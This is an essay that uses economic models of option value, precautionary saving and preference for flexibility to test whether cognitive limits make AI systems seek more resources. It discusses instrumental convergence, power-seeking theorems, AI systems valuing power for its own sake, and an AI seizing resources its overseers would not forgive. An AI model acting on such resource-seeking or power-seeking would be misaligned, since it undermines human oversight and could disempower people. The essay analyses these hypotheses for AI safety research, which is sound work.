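# Option value and precautionary saving as models of bounded agents: do cognitive limits make AI systems seek more resources?

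## The claim that limited agents seek more resources, and the terms needed to test it

Option value is the value of being able to choose later instead of having to choose now. Precautionary saving is the extra saving people do because the future is uncertain. Economists use models of both to explain ordinary behavior, such as a firm delaying the construction of a factory or a household keeping money in the bank that it could have spent. In these models, an agent (a person, an organisation, or anything else that chooses actions in pursuit of goals) gives up something now to be less exposed to uncertainty later.

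Writers on AI safety sometimes extend this reasoning to AI systems. If uncertainty makes an agent hold reserves, then an AI system that forecasts badly or plans only a few moves ahead should seek more general-purpose resources than a perfect planner would. These are resources useful for many ends, such as money, energy and computing power. If this is right, limiting an AI system's abilities does not prevent it from seeking more resources.

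### Three claims inside instrumental convergence

The background to this idea is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with many different final goals (goals they have for their own sake) will pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. It will resist being switched off, because it can't play chess once it is off. It will also try to get more space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, added that the robot would want money for chess books and tutors, and described such drives as tendencies that a system acts on unless something explicitly contradicts them.

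Omohundro's reasoning rests on expected utility, the standard account of rational choice in economics. A utility function gives every outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. To rate an action *a*, the agent multiplies the utility *u* of each possible outcome *x* by its probability *p* and adds up the products:

EU(*a*) = *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*x*ₙ)

The agent then takes the action with the highest total. An unbounded agent calculates this total for every available course of action, without error and without using any resources. It can still be uncertain, since no amount of thought reveals how a fair die will fall, but it always works out what its information implies.

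The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its best-known wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom argues that certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates are survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

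David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes three claims, each a good deal stronger than the one before, so establishing one does not establish the next. Goal realisation is the claim that certain things would help achieve a wide range of goals. Goal pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic goal pursuit is the claim that they would pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. For example, most people have plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about other people, fairness and the law.

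An agent may have reasons other than scruples not to pursue something that would help it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives the example of becoming a billionaire. The wealth would be useful, but it is not worth the time it would take to get, and the attempt would probably fail. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a related warning that showing a strategy beats doing nothing does not show that anyone sensible would choose it. For example, a $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but so would a $400 one.

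The claim about limited agents is a claim about goal pursuit: they pursue resources more than an unbounded agent would. It could be true of agents that keep slightly more than they need and endanger nobody.

### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the claim is this:

1. Bounded agents, meaning agents with limits on forecasting, planning depth, deliberation or reliable execution, face more uncertainty about what they will need.
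2. Uncertainty raises the value of flexibility and reserves.
3. Bounded agents act on that value.
4. The result is more resource-seeking than an unbounded agent would show.

The last line is the conclusion, but it also assumes that agents get flexibility and reserves by acquiring more resources rather than by some easier means, so it needs testing like the other three.

A version of this intuition appears in a comment on *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a forum post about theorems on when optimal agents seek power. Vanessa Kosoy suggested that "gaining power is more robust to inaccuracies of the model" than more direct routes to a goal are. Kosoy imagined a random network of points joined by one-way links, in which a powerful point has paths to most of the others. If a few links turn out to be missing, an agent at a powerful point can usually find another route, while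 an agent on a single direct path may be stuck. Kosoy offered this as a conjecture about what would serve an agent well, not as a finding about what agents do.

In the post's example, a student can go to college, which opens two careers, or to trade school, which opens a third and still allows college afterwards. Suppose students know which career is best for them, and each career is equally likely to be the best. Then two in three should go straight to college, because trade school would be a detour for them. A student who doesn't yet know, but expects to find out along the way, has an additional reason to start at trade school, because it keeps all three careers open. Premise 1 amounts to the claim that bounded agents are more often undecided in this way.

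An agent that is unsure whether it has met its goal can keep using resources even when the goal is tiny. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use further resources to check that there really are 32 and that they meet the specification, and then keep repeating the tests. The benefit of each round shrinks steeply, but the agent continues as long as no other action has higher expected utility. The testing never ends because the agent gives up nothing it cares about by continuing, whereas most agents would.

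The original literature, however, tends to link resource seeking to greater ability. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to recognise their instrumental reasons more reliably, and adds that agents without easy means of acquiring resources may often find the investment not worth making. According to Arbital, convergence "becomes truer" as agents grow more effective. Two very powerful chess engines, for example, are likely to solve a problem the same way, whereas weak engines have individual quirks. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and of gambles over outcomes, that it can bring about. Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may predict rather little about agents in a crowded world where seeking power is risky and rules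 out other goods, such as a quiet life.

These points do not directly contradict the four premises, because they concern how well an agent recognizes the use of resources and how easily it can get them, whereas premises 1 and 2 concern how much a reserve would be worth to it. But they mean that comparing a weak agent with a strong one can mislead. A test that isolates the limit's effect takes two agents with the same goals, starting resources and opportunities, and gives only one of them the limit.

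The claim needs to specify which cognitive limit is involved. *Why powerful instrumental reasoning is by default misaligned*, an essay on AI alignment, states that more resources help an agent even when it is highly uncertain about the future. It also discusses proposals to curb power-seeking by narrowing an AI's "cognitive horizon" (the stretch of time, budget or part of the world that its plans take into account). Uncertainty and a narrow horizon are both cognitive limits, but uncertainty leaves the incentive to seek resources in place, while a narrow horizon would reduce it if the proposals work.

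### Four kinds of limit, and whether the agent knows about them

The idea that a theory of choice should account for an agent's limits goes back to Herbert Simon, who held that real agents lack the information, computing capacity and time to optimise over all possible futures. Instead, they "satisfice", or look for an option that is good enough. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies this idea to present-day AI agents. It treats resource budgets, delegation, appeals to a human supervisor and decisions to stop as ways for an agent to manage its own limits, and none of these consists of accumulating resources.

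Testing the claim requires distinguishing four limits. The first is poor forecasts, as when a baker cannot tell whether tomorrow's customers will want eighty loaves or two hundred. The second is a short planning horizon, as when a student plans each week carefully but has not yet thought about the exam in June. The third is time-consuming deliberation, as when someone would need a month of evenings to find the best of forty pension plans. The fourth is faulty execution, as when a cook knows the recipe but puts in salt instead of sugar.

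Premise 1 fits the baker best. The student may feel no uncertainty at all, because their plan doesn't include June or any need to prepare for it. The pension saver is uncertain but can resolve this with effort, and extra options increase the effort required. Gallow also counts this against larger sets of options. The cook is uncertain about their own actions, and either a second bag of sugar or a label on the jar would help with that.

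In all four cases, a bounded agent can be sophisticated, meaning that it knows its limits and allows for them, or naive, meaning that it acts as if it had none. An example with invented prices helps illustrate the difference. A traveller has a meeting with a 50% chance of overrunning. A ticket for either the early or the late train costs £20, and a flexible ticket valid on both costs £30. If the traveller holds an early ticket and the meeting overruns, they must buy a new ticket for £40. If they hold a late ticket and the meeting ends on time, they face an empty evening, which they would pay £40 to avoid. Either fixed ticket therefore has an expected cost of £20 + ½ × £40 = £40, so the flexible ticket is the best buy.

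A traveller who can always foresee how the meeting will go buys the right fixed ticket and pays £20. A sophisticated traveller who cannot foresee it buys the flexible ticket and pays £30. A naive traveller who cannot foresee it either, but feels sure that the meeting will end on time, buys the early ticket and pays £40 on average. The last two travellers have the same limit and the same need for flexibility, but only the sophisticated one buys it. If the chance of an overrun is below one in four or above three in four, a fixed ticket is the better choice even for a traveller who knows that chance exactly.

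Premise 3 therefore needs sophistication or a substitute for it. Sophistication is an ability, and an agent may lack it for the same reasons that it forecasts badly. According to Arbital, for example, a system does not automatically see more computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program that achieves more of its goals with more computing power. The entry also describes how a system could come to seek computing power without this understanding. If programmers add computing power and the system then does better, training can reinforce whatever behaviour goes with getting more.

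In *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, TurnTrout suggests that AI agents trained end to end might value power for its own sake, in addition to any instrumental reasons for seeking it. One commenter interpreted this as a kind of over-learning, in which seeking power works so often that the agent tends to seek too much of it. Such an agent would fit the conclusion of the four-premise argument but wouldn't support the argument itself, because its behaviour would not depend on how uncertain it was.

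### Discounting, risk aversion and irreversibility

Three more terms from decision theory appear in all the models. The first, discounting, means giving less weight to a benefit the later it comes. With a discount factor β between 0 and 1, a benefit *k* steps away counts for β*ᵏ* of its full value. A benefit ten steps away therefore keeps about 35 per cent of its value at β = 0.9 and about 0.1 per cent at β = 0.5.

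A low discount factor β is different from a short planning horizon, though people discussing the forum post treated them as the same. The post's author replied that the theorems concern an agent that computes the best policy for its discount factor, however low. Such an agent can foresee distant outcomes but gives them little weight. An agent with a short planning horizon would care about those outcomes, but it can compute only what lies a few steps ahead. The author agreed that gaining power is a good heuristic for this second kind of agent.

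Risk aversion is preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Economists often measure it by ρ, the degree of relative risk aversion, in the utility function *u*(*c*) = *c*^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), where *c* is the agent's consumption (at ρ = 1 the function becomes the logarithm of *c*). For example, an agent with ρ = 0 values an even chance of 50 or 150 at its average, 100. An agent with ρ = 1 would accept a sure 87 instead, and one with ρ = 2 would accept a sure 75. An agent that dislikes a gamble does not necessarily save more when it faces one. Whether it does depends on a separate property of its preferences, which economists call prudence.

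An irreversible action is one the agent cannot undo, or can undo only with great difficulty. Felling an old tree is irreversible, while pruning it mostly is not. The distinction matters when an agent acts on a bad forecast, because it can correct a reversible choice with only the effort of switching back, but is largely stuck with an irreversible one.

### Where the economic models bear on the premises

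Whether limits create the relevant kind of uncertainty (premise 1) is partly a question about ambiguity, where the agent does not know the probabilities. The traveller above could at least put the chance of an overrun at one half. A poor forecaster may have no such estimate, and choosing without one requires different decision rules.

Most of the theory concerns premise 2, that uncertainty raises the value of flexibility and reserves, but different theories deal with each. Quasi-option value concerns flexibility. It is the gain an agent expects from learning more before it decides, given that it has postponed an irreversible action. Theories of menus, or sets of options from which an agent will choose later, also concern flexibility, as do the power-seeking theorems, which address how often optimal agents keep options open when their goals could be almost anything. Precautionary saving concerns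 reserves. A prudent agent saves in case its future income is low, even if it doesn't expect to learn anything.

Whether bounded agents act on the value of a reserve (premise 3) is an empirical question. Households, companies, foraging animals and language-model agents all have the four kinds of limits in different combinations, and researchers have measured what they store or save and which options they keep open.

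Premise 4, that the outcome is more resource-seeking overall, depends on how large a reserve an agent wants and what could replace it. In buffer-stock models of saving, the agent accumulates resources only until they reach a target ratio to its normal income. Insurance can substitute for a reserve, and so can hedging, which means arranging what one holds so that no single error is ruinous, as opposed to accumulation, which means holding more in total. The premise also depends on how the agent would get the resources. If that takes an irreversible step, such as a seizure that its overseers would not forgive, the value of waiting is also a reason to delay that step.

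## Waiting for information before an irreversible choice

A planner in charge of a tract of wild land can develop it irreversibly now, or leave it wild and decide again in a few years. The planner knows what each choice would bring in the meantime but not what it would bring later, because biologists have not yet studied the species on the land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry (1974) used a two-period model of this problem to show that the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for leaving the land alone at first.

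Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a simple version of the model. Let *B*₁(0) be the first-period benefit of preserving the tract and *B*₁(1) the first-period benefit of developing it. The second-period benefits, *B*₂(0, θ) and *B*₂(1, θ), also depend on an unknown fact θ, such as whether a plant on the land has medical uses. If the planner still won't know θ in the second period, preserving now is worth

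*B*₁(0) + max{E[*B*₂(0, θ)], E[*B*₂(1, θ)]},

where E is the probability-weighted average and max picks the larger of two numbers. If the planner will know θ by then, preserving now is worth

*B*₁(0) + E[max{*B*₂(0, θ), *B*₂(1, θ)}].

The second expression is never smaller than the first, because a planner who sees θ before choosing does at least as well on average as one who chooses without seeing it. The difference between the two expressions is the quasi-option value. Developing now is worth *B*₁(1) + E[*B*₂(1, θ)] whether or not the planner later learns θ, because the planner has no later choice to make.

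The model assumes that benefits are proportional to the area developed, so the best choice is always all or nothing. It also assumes that the news arrives whether or not the planner develops, and that the planner cares only about the average benefit, so the result does not depend on risk aversion.

### Three decision-makers

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, compares three decision-makers who face the same irreversible investment. One thinks it must invest now or never. Another realises that it can postpone the investment, but expects to know no more later than it does today. The last expects to learn the facts before it chooses again. Call the value that each puts on not investing today *N*, *P* and *L*. Then

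*L* − *N* = (*L* − *P*) + (*P* − *N*).

Traeger calls the left-hand side the full value of sophistication. On the right, *L* − *P* is the quasi-option value, the gain from learning, and *P* − *N* is the "simple option value", the gain from being able to invest later even without learning. The project's net present value is the value of investing today minus the value of never investing. Investing today is best only if the net present value is at least as large as the sum of the two option values.

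In Traeger's first example, an investment costs 1 and pays back either 2 or 0, with equal probability. Its net present value is ½ × 2 − 1 = 0. Postponing it without learning anything is also worth 0. An agent that will learn the payoff by the next period can wait and invest only if the payoff is 2. This gives it a net gain of 1 half the time, one period later. The quasi-option value is therefore β/2, where β is the discount factor, and waiting is better than investing now.

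If the good payoff is 4 instead of 2, the net present value rises to 1. The simple option value is now β, because a postponed investment still has an expected net payoff of 1. The quasi-option value remains β/2, because learning still lets the agent avoid a 50% chance of losing 1. Waiting is therefore worth 3β/2, which beats investing now only if β is above 2/3. An agent that gives little weight to the future should invest at once, even though it could learn something valuable by waiting.

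The three decision-makers also differ in how much planning they do. The now-or-never agent considers a single choice, and the postponing agent considers a sequence of them. The learning agent needs a separate plan for each combination of news it might receive, and ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers. An agent with a short planning horizon may therefore never make the calculation that would lead it to wait.

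### Poor forecasts, weak learning and slow thinking

Traeger's decision-makers learn either everything or nothing. As an illustration of the cases in between, let the net payoff of the investment be +*s* or −*s* with equal chance. Before the second period, the agent gets a signal that is right with probability *q*, where *q* = ½ is no better than a coin toss. After a good signal, the agent expects *qs* − (1 − *q*)*s* = (2*q* − 1)*s* and invests. After a bad signal, it expects to lose the same amount and stays out. A good signal comes half the time, so

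quasi-option value = β × ½ × (2*q* − 1)*s* = β*s*(*q* − ½).

With *s* = 1 and *q* = 1 this is Traeger's β/2.

Cognitive limits can affect both *s* and *q*. An agent that knows little about what an action will bring must allow for a wide range of outcomes, which makes *s* large. But if it is also bad at interpreting evidence, it will still know little when it has to decide, which brings *q* close to ½. At β = 0.9 the two effects combine as follows:

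| Stakes *s* | Signal accuracy *q* | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0 |

An agent that could already foresee the outcome would also have a quasi-option value of zero, because it would have nothing left to learn. An agent gains the most from waiting if it is ignorant now and will be well informed later. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, states that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved.

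In the symmetric example, any signal better than a coin toss has some value, but this is not true if the agent already leans one way. For the project that costs 1 and pays 4 or 0, the expected net payoff after a bad signal is 3(1 − *q*) − *q* = 3 − 4*q*, which is still positive if *q* is below ¾. An agent whose signal is right 70 per cent of the time would invest whatever the signal was, so it has no reason to wait. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, proves more generally, for land development, that the prospect of learning changes today's choice only if the agent might find out that the choice was a mistake. Graham-Tomasi also proves that the premium on not committing rises with the quality of the signal and with the spread of the agent's initial beliefs, which correspond to *q* and *s* in the formula.

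Faulty execution has the same effect as a worse signal. If an agent whose signal is right 90 per cent of the time does the opposite of what it intends one time in ten, it does the right thing only 82 per cent of the time.

The case for extra waiting is strongest when the agent's limit is slow deliberation. An unbounded agent gains from waiting only if news arrives from outside, but a slow agent can also learn by thinking. For example, someone who receives a sixty-page contract and can't absorb it at a glance has a reason to sign it tomorrow instead of today, even if nothing happens overnight, because they can use the time to work through it.

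All of this assumes that the agent knows it will learn. A naive agent that expects to learn nothing gives the quasi-option value no weight. If it is offered the project that pays 4 or 0, it invests at once for an expected gain of 1, although waiting to learn the payoff would be worth 1.35 at β = 0.9. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) show in *Quasi-Option Value* that a decision-maker who ignores the possibility of learning always understates the advantage of preservation and so leans towards immediate development.

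An agent that overrates its ability to learn makes the opposite mistake. At β = 0.8, an agent that believes its signal is perfect expects 1.2 from waiting. If the signal is right only three times in four, waiting yields 0.8 on average, less than the 1 from investing immediately.

People seem to take future information into account, at least when someone draws their attention to it. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) reports a laboratory experiment with portfolio and investment choices. Subjects who expected more information took less irreversible positions, as Henry's theory predicts. The OECD chapter describes a survey of 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. To give up a year in which they could learn more, they required compensation of over 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvement on average. In another survey,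 residents of a Sardinian city put a premium on cautious plans for a nearby wetland after the researchers told them that more could be learned about it. But these respondents were told about the opportunity to learn, which a naive agent would fail to notice by itself.

### What quasi-option value does and does not measure

Quasi-option value is never negative, but committing immediately can still be right. The economist A. Myrick Freeman disputed that it was always positive, and Fisher and Hanemann replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of preservation, which can be positive or negative. In Traeger's second example with β = 0.5, the quasi-option value is 0.25 and the simple option value is 0.5, so their sum of 0.75 is less than the 1 that the agent gets by investing now.

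Quasi-option value is also confused with the value of information. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that they are distinct. The value of information is how much better an agent can do with the information than without it, if it makes the best choice in each case. Quasi-option value is the same kind of difference, but calculated on the condition that the agent has not committed itself. At β = 0.5, the agent in the example invests now whether or not it could learn something later, so the information is worth nothing to it. At β = 0.8, the information raises the best it can do from 1 to 1.2, so it would give up at most 0.2 for the chance to wait and learn, although its quasi-option value is 0.4. Research on real options, which treats an investment opportunity like a financial option, uses a net figure like the 0.2.

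Fisher and Hanemann illustrate the size of the effect with a partly hypothetical calculation about a perennial wild relative of corn from the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Breeders might use the plant to make corn cheaper to grow. They assumed a 25 per cent chance that preserving its habitat would bring any such benefit and a 90 per cent chance that developing the land would be profitable. The expected future benefit was $3.111 billion from development and only $0.763 billion from preservation. Even so, the quasi-option value was $0.328 billion, so the planner should develop the land now only if the current benefits of development exceed those of preservation by at least that much.

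Quasi-option value corrects the error of planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages and ignore that they can decide later. Freeman agrees with Fisher and Hanemann that it is not an extra benefit to add to a complete calculation. An agent that already plans for each piece of news it might receive has included the value of waiting, so a built-in bonus for keeping its options open would make it count that value twice and wait too long.

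### When the agent learns only by acting

In the cases so far, the information arrives by itself or through research that leaves the land untouched. Freeman, and separately Miller and Lad, pointed out in 1984 that sometimes only development brings the information, which changes the conclusion. For example, an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil. An agent in this position learns nothing by waiting, so it has a reason to take at least part of the irreversible action.

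How much the agent should do depends on how quickly acting produces information. Freeman assumed that any amount of development, however small, reveals everything, so the agent should either develop fully or run the smallest possible trial. Suppose the project that pays 4 or 0 can be divided, and investing in a tiny share reveals what the rest will pay. The trial then costs almost nothing, and the agent is in nearly the same position as one that learns by waiting, so it should run the trial if β is above 2/3 and otherwise invest everything at once.

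Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, assume instead that the chance of learning rises with the amount developed. For instance, a company that drills deeper is more likely to find out whether there is oil. They define the "testing value" as the gain from being able to learn this way in addition to any news that arrives independently. Being able to test often makes partial development the best choice. Without testing, the best choice in their model is to develop everything or nothing, so testing can lead the agent to preserve more.

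Fisher and Hanemann think that learning by waiting is more often the relevant case for environmental decisions, since biologists can study a forest without anyone felling it. Whether a limited agent can learn by waiting depends partly on its abilities. It can if it is able to simulate the consequences of an action or read about others who took it. If it learns only from its own experience, it will sometimes have to take an irreversible step to find out whether the step was wise.

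### When better information does not favour waiting

When an agent must commit fully or not at all, the prospect of better information never makes it more willing to commit, because the information is useful only if it has not yet committed. Epstein (1980) proves this in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*. When the choice is a matter of degree, such as how much land to pave or how much money to spend, the prospect of better information can raise or lower the amount chosen first, and Epstein derives a condition that determines which.

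Let *x* be the first choice and π the probabilities that the agent will assign to the possible states of the world when it makes its second choice. *J*(*x*, π) is the highest expected utility the agent can then reach. Better information moves π further from where it started, towards certainty. Epstein's condition concerns the marginal value of *x*, the amount by which *J* rises when *x* increases slightly. If this marginal value is a convex function of π (one that curves upwards), its average rises as the possible values of π spread out, and better information leads the agent to choose a larger *x*. If it is concave (curving downwards), better information leads to a smaller *x*. If it is neither, better information can raise or lower *x*, depending on the particular information and beliefs.

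In Epstein's main example, a planner decides how much farmland to leave unpaved, and a highway can't be turned back into a farm. An extra hectare of farmland adds no value in the second period if the planner then wants to pave it anyway. Otherwise, its value rises in proportion to the probabilities that favour farming. Because this value is flat at zero and then rises in a straight line, it is a convex function of the probabilities. Better information therefore raises the hectare's expected value, so a planner who expects such information leaves more farmland unpaved.

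The result does not carry over to saving. Epstein found that a consumer who will soon know more might spend less or more now, depending on their preferences, even though spending is irreversible in the sense that it leaves less wealth to spend or save later. One reason they might spend more is that better information will let them make better use of whatever wealth is left, so they may need less of it. Expecting to learn more can also raise or lower a firm's demand for capital. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) discusses an example in which a firm that expects to learn its selling price buys less capital if labour can easily replace capital in production, and more if it can't.

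Epstein also distinguishes learning sooner about something uncertain from being less uncertain about it from the start. Both make a risk-averse agent better off, but Epstein shows that their effects on what the agent does first have no general relationship. The claim that limited agents seek more resources assumes that they face greater uncertainty, so a theorem about earlier information does not settle it.

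Economists disagree about how often the prospect of learning favours flexibility when choices are a matter of degree. Narain and colleagues argue that it does so widely. They point out that conditions such as Epstein's are sufficient but not necessary, and consider the real exceptions special cases. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies one exception, which is agents with a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, who strongly dislike uneven consumption over time. By contrast, Salanié and Treich (2009) show in *Option Value and Flexibility* that the direction of better information's effect is definite only for a narrow class of problems, although this class includes the standard models. If the agent's first choice is not irreversible but can be reversed at a smoothly rising cost, the prospect of learning may no longer favour flexibility, even in a version of Arrow and Fisher's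 forest example.

Jones and Ostroy argued in 1984 that investors hold money, the most familiar general-purpose resource, because it lets them respond to news about other assets. Salanié and Treich gave an example in which an investor chooses a portfolio, learns about future returns and then pays a transaction cost to rearrange it. In their model, the prospect of better information had no effect on how much money the investor held at first, however large the transaction costs. Jones and Ostroy's result depended on a different assumption, that investors could hold only limited quantities of other assets.

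## When more options help a limited agent and when they hurt it

In models of irreversible choice, planners and investors know what they want and are uncertain only about the world. An agent may also be uncertain about what it will want. For example, a diner who books a table in March for a meal in June may not know whether they will want steak or salad, so they have a reason to pick a restaurant that serves both.

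Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, turned this into a formal theory. The agent first picks a menu and later picks one option from it. It has a preference for flexibility if it ranks every menu at least as high as any smaller menu contained in it. Kreps proved that an agent with this preference, and a few other regularities, ranks menus as if it gave each menu *x* the value

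*V*(*x*) = Σ*ₛ* max{*U*(*b*, *s*) : *b* in *x*}.

Here *s* ranges over the tastes the agent might turn out to have, and *U*(*b*, *s*) is how much it would value option *b* if it had taste *s*. The agent expects to know its taste by the time it orders, so it finds the value of the best option on the menu for each taste and adds up these values.

Suppose the diner might have either of two tastes. Steak is worth 4 under the first and 1 under the second, while salad is worth 1 and 3. A menu with only steak is then worth 4 + 1 = 5, a menu with only salad is worth 1 + 3 = 4, and a menu with both is worth 4 + 3 = 7. Adding a soup worth 2 under either taste doesn't change the menu's value of 7, because the soup is never the best choice. A diner who was sure of having the first taste would value the steak menu and the menu with both dishes equally, at 4. Someone who strictly prefers a menu with both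 dishes to a menu with either one alone therefore reveals that they are unsure what they will want.

### Agents that know their foresight is incomplete

In 1992 Kreps also interpreted the same formula as a model of unforeseen contingencies, which are possibilities that an agent does not think of when it decides. For example, people who sign a long contract usually know that something will come up that the contract does not cover, though they can't say what. Kreps asked how to recognise "a self-aware inability to predict all future contingencies" (quoted in Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998, *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*), and proposed looking at how much flexibility the agent wants to keep. On this interpretation, the different tastes stand for the different ways an option might turn out better or worse, for reasons the agent cannot list.

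The agent wants options here because its foresight is limited, which makes this the best formal support for premise 2, that uncertainty raises the value of flexibility and reserves. But not every gap in foresight makes an agent want more options. Dekel and colleagues give the example of choosing a route to work. Roadworks, ambulances and many other things could matter, and nobody considers them all, but a driver with a good estimate of how long each route takes loses nothing by overlooking them.

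A technical weakness of Kreps's theory is that an agent's choices do not reveal which tastes it considers possible. For example, an agent choosing among menus drawn from three dishes might rank them only by length, preferring longer ones. It might foresee three tastes, with a different dish worth 1 under each and the others worth nothing. Or it might foresee three tastes that rank the dishes strictly, with values of 2, 1 and 0 in rotation. Both accounts predict the same ranking of menus. Choices therefore cannot establish that one agent foresees more possibilities than another, which the claim about limited agents requires.

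Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) solved this in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* by letting menus include lotteries, such as a coin toss between two dishes. For example, a menu might offer the first dish and a coin toss between the second and third. Including another coin toss, between the first and second dishes, adds nothing to the menu's value on the first account but raises it from 4.5 to 5 on the second. With enough such comparisons, the agent's choices determine a single set of possible tastes, provided each taste obeys expected utility.

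Dekel and colleagues prove that if agent A gains from every addition to a menu that agent B gains from, then A's set of possible tastes includes all of B's. The converse holds for agents that fit Kreps's formula, because an addition that improves the best choice under some taste increases the sum for any agent that considers that taste possible. An agent that foresees more possibilities therefore values more kinds of options, although the theorem does not determine how much it values them.

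The tastes in these theorems are the ones the agent foresees, which may be far fewer than the ones it will actually have. An agent that forecasts poorly may therefore want too little flexibility. *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Ahn and Sarver, 2013) shows how to detect this by comparing the menus an agent picks with what it later picks from them. For example, a diner who saw no value in having salad on the menu, but who then orders it one evening in three and not just to break a tie between equally good dishes, failed to foresee one of their own tastes.

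People can overestimate how well they know their future preferences. Thunström, Nordström and Shogren (2015), in *Certainty and Overconfidence in Future Preferences for Food*, asked people in Stockholm to choose two of 13 familiar snacks for that day, for the following week and for the week after. They also asked how certain participants were of each choice and what they would pay for the right to change it. Of the 62 who came to all three sessions, 45 per cent correctly predicted both snacks they would want a week later, although their average stated certainty was around 80 per cent. More overconfident participants were willing to pay less for the right to change their choices.

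Forty-nine participants offered no money for the option to change their choice for the third week. When the researchers asked them again on the day, only seven were willing to pay. Each snack was worth only about $1.50, so people lost little by getting the wrong one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that overconfidence lowers demand for flexibility than of how much people lose as a result.

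### When working out what to choose is costly

Kreps's diner knows their taste when the waiter arrives and picks the right dish without effort. Ergin and Sarver (2010), in *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation*, drop this assumption. Their agent has to think to find out which option it prefers, and thinking has a cost. In simplified notation, a menu *x* is worth

*V*(*x*) = max over *G* of {E[max over *b* in *x* of E(*U*(*b*) | *G*)] − *k*(*G*)},

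where *G* is a way of thinking about the choice and *k*(*G*) is what it costs. The agent picks the way of thinking that is worth most after subtracting its cost, and then takes the option that looks best in the light of what it has worked out.

Suppose a menu has two dishes, one worth 10 to the diner and the other worth nothing, and the diner has to think to find out which is which. If the effort of thinking reduces the diner's payoff by *k*, the menu is worth 10 − *k* to a diner who thinks and 5 to one who picks blindly. Another restaurant serves a single dish that is certain to be worth 7. A diner with *k* = 2 prefers the menu, which is worth 8 to them, whereas a diner with *k* = 4 prefers the single dish, because the menu is worth only 6. Ergin and Sarver prove in general that the more effort thinking takes, the less menus are worth relative to single options.

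Some added options are worth nothing to such an agent even though it would sometimes choose them. If the first restaurant adds a dish that is certain to be worth 8, the diner with *k* = 2 can take it without thinking, or think at a cost of 2 and get 10. Either way they net 8, as before. *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences* (2025) uses such additions, which make the agent indifferent between thinking and not thinking, to characterise a broad class of models of costly information.

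An agent that deliberates slowly can therefore benefit from more time, but gains less than a fast one from more options. For example, a slow reader benefits from an extra day to review a sixty-page contract, but would benefit much less than a fast reader from having forty such contracts to choose from.

A slow thinker also has a reason not to plan too far ahead. In Ergin and Sarver's main example, a coin toss decides whether a diner eats at a seafood or a steak restaurant. If thinking takes effort, the diner would rather see how the coin lands before deciding what to order, because the effort of choosing between tuna and salmon is wasted if they end up at the steak restaurant. Such an agent may want to keep options for many contingencies, but it does better to examine them only when it needs them.

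In this model, adding options to a menu never makes the agent worse off, because it can ignore them. This assumes that reading the menu takes no effort and that the agent knows which options are worth thinking about. But deciding how much to think is itself difficult, and so is deciding how much to think about that decision. Ergin and Sarver acknowledge this regress and present their formula as a description of how the agent behaves, not of the calculations it makes. An agent that is bad at deciding what to ignore could be worse off with a longer menu.

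### When a longer menu is worse

*The Price of Flexibility* (Ortoleva, 2008) models an agent that dislikes long menus. Suppose one mobile phone company offers three plans, a second offers those three and three more, and a third offers 40, including those six. A customer may prefer the second company to both of the others. In Ortoleva's model, the value of a menu is the value of its contents minus the cost of thinking about it. The value of the contents works much as it does in Kreps's theory, and the cost of thinking is zero for a menu with a single option. If the contents of the three menus are worth 6, 8 and 9, and the costs of thinking are 1, 2 and 5, the menus are worth 5, 6 and 4 to the customer.

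Ortoleva divides the effort of thinking into searching, which increases with the number of options, and introspection, which depends on how precisely the agent has to know its own tastes to pick the best one. Choosing among forty nearly identical plans takes a lot of searching, while choosing between two very different careers takes little searching but may take a great deal of introspection.

Ortoleva cites an experiment by Salgado in which participants could choose from 50 lotteries or first have a computer narrow the set to five at random. They could not see the five before deciding. A minority chose the smaller set, 48 per cent when the full set had 50 lotteries and 32 per cent when it had 25. An agent of the kind that Ergin and Sarver describe would gain nothing from this, because it could look at any five lotteries in the full set and ignore the rest. Fear of regret is an unlikely explanation,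 because people behaved much the same whether or not they knew they would later learn which lottery had been best.

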